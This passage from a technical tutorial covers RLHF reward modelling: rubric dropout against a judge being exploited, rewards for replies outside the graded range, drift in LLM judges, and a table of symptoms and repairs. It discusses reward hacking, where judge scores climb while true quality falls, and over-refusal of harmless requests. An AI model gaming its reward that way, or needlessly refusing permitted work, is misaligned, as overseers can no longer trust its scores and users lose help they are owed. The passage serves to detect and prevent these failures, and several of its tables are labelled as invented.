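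The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers. In the ordinary medical run with the largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72 percent. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

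| Criteria removed | Medical: best score | Medical: average late in training | Science: best score | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. With half the criteria removed, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its best value, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Using the model from its best point in training would have improved the score more than dropout did, which is another reason to check the model several times during the run. Removing about 60 percent of the medical criteria lowered the average score late in training to 27.7, below the average for ordinary training.

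Similar criteria can weaken the effect of random removal. If two criteria both reward a clear structure and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. For the medical model with 4 billion parameters, two runs with 50 percent dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training. Ordinary training scored 23.2, so only the first run suggests a clear benefit. The reported 2.8-point gain from removing similar criteria together also depends on which runs are compared, since the better of the two ordinary dropout runs beat both runs that removed similar criteria together.

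Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. It also shouldn't remove an essential safety criterion, even for one step. Yang and colleagues mention exempting such criteria from dropout but didn't test this.

### Replies outside the range that people graded

Grades cover only the kinds of replies that raters saw. Suppose raters graded chicken replies of 60 to 240 words for "not too verbose", and the reward model learned the sloping part of the earlier curve, (260 − n) / 200. It correctly predicts 1 for a 60-word reply, but it predicts 1.25 for a ten-word reply, which people would also grade 1. Training then rewards cutting replies below 60 words, even though people wouldn't grade them any higher.

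A developer can prevent this error by limiting predictions to between 0 and 1. But replies can also change in ways that length doesn't capture. For example, the model might start writing 120-word replies made entirely of sentence fragments, a kind of reply absent from the reward model's training data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more of the original data may not help. A reward model that can't represent people's judgements exactly has to approximate them, and training fits that approximation to the responses in its data. Once the policy produces different responses, a different approximation would be more accurate, so even unlimited grades for the early responses may not produce the best policy.

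To test for this, the developer can record the range of lengths, formats and request types in the graded data, and find which of the trained model's replies fall outside it. People then grade a sample from inside the range and a sample from outside. These results are invented:

| Replies | Share before training | Share after training | Average error of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the graded range | 98% | 60% | 0.06 |
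| Outside the graded range | 2% | 40% | 0.31 |

A large error only outside the range suggests missing data. If the error is also large inside the range, the reward model was probably poor from the start, or people now use the scale differently.

To fix this, the developer adds people's grades for the new replies, retrains the reward model and resumes training from a point before the replies left the range. The developer then has to test again, because the next round may produce another kind of reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data repeatedly in this way and using requests designed to provoke failures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) suggests grading replies that receive unusually high rewards but have little support from independent checks.

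### When the scale itself moves

The meaning of a grade can also change over time. After reading hundreds of 400-word replies, a rater may start to find a 200-word reply short. A language-model judge may change when its provider releases a new version. In either case, the trained model can appear to improve or get worse when its replies haven't changed.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of judges that score essays. All five changed how severe the judge was, and at least four also changed its agreement score, weighted kappa. Kappa moved in different directions even within one model family, rising by roughly 0.04 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and falling by roughly 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6. A correction that worked for one update may therefore be wrong for the next.

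To test for drift, the developer can keep a fixed set of anchor replies with people's original grades and regularly have the current judge rescore them. The replies never change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. The same test works for raters if the developer mixes old replies in with new ones on their form.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this into a continuous check. A program starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it each time the judge rescores an anchor reply:

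new total = old total × (1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap))

The gap is the judge's score minus people's grade, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The multiplier λ is the size of a bet that the judge has become stricter, and the program sets it using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second total tracks a bet that the judge has become more lenient, so the chance that either total ever raises a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however often someone checks them. For example, if the judge becomes 0.2 stricter on every anchor reply, the converted gap changes by 0.1. With λ fixed at 1, the total grows by 10 percent with each reply and passes 40 after 39 replies.

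Li tested this on a judge that changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, and the method attributed the change in scores to the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt changed the scores, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75 percent of the cases where nothing had changed. If the anchor replies and the model's own scores both set off alarms at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. The model may also have got worse, so the developer should rescore its replies after repairing the judge.

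The repair depends on how the scale has changed. Here are two invented cases:

| Anchor reply | People's grade | Judge's original score | Judge's score after a shift | Judge's score after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Multiplying each score by 1.5 and subtracting 0.4 restores the original scores after the shift, but no formula can restore them after the collapse, because the judge no longer scores the three replies differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a similar collapse when a judge moved from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave 93 percent of research proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the top-scoring group changed. After such a collapse, the developer has to return to the old version or find another judge, and then score the affected replies again. The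 paper describes an audit of about 200 calls to the judge that can identify such failures before anyone relies on the new version.

If raters have drifted, the developer should go over the anchors with them and redo the affected grades. This is easier if every grade is recorded with its date, the rater or judge who gave it and the version of the instructions. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends recording the version of the policy in force with each score, so that a change in the rules isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

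### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it | Step to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's scores rise but people's grades don't | The judge credits criteria that the replies don't meet | Have people or stronger judges review newly credited criteria | Training, with a stricter judge and an earlier stopping point |
| Replies meet more criteria but people like them less overall | The list leaves out an important fault | Grade the same replies with and without the list | Writing the question and the criteria |
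| The average improves but very low grades become more common | High grades on some replies or criteria hide failures on others | Compare the full distribution for each criterion | Combining the criteria, perhaps with a gate |
| Quick answers are too long and complex ones are incomplete | A fixed length penalty | Compare grades for length and completeness by type of request | Training, with grades for each request in place of the penalty |
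| Over-refusal rises while harmful compliance falls | The training signal gives too little weight to needless refusals | Test harmless and harmful requests separately, and count partial refusals | Writing the caution criteria, or setting their weights |
| Over-refusal and harmful compliance both rise | The model has become worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones | Read its failures on pairs of similar requests | Collecting grades, with more examples near the boundary |
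| Rewards are wrong mainly for new kinds of replies | Training has left the range that people graded | Compare errors inside and outside that range | Collecting grades, then retraining the reward model |
| Scores for unchanged anchor replies move | The judge or the raters use the scale differently | Rescore the anchor replies and compare them with the original grades | Converting the scores, or judging the replies again if the scale has collapsed |
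| Raters disagree about new replies more than about old ones | The instructions don't cover the new replies, or people have different standards | Repeat some ratings and ask raters for their reasons | Writing the question, or combining the raters |
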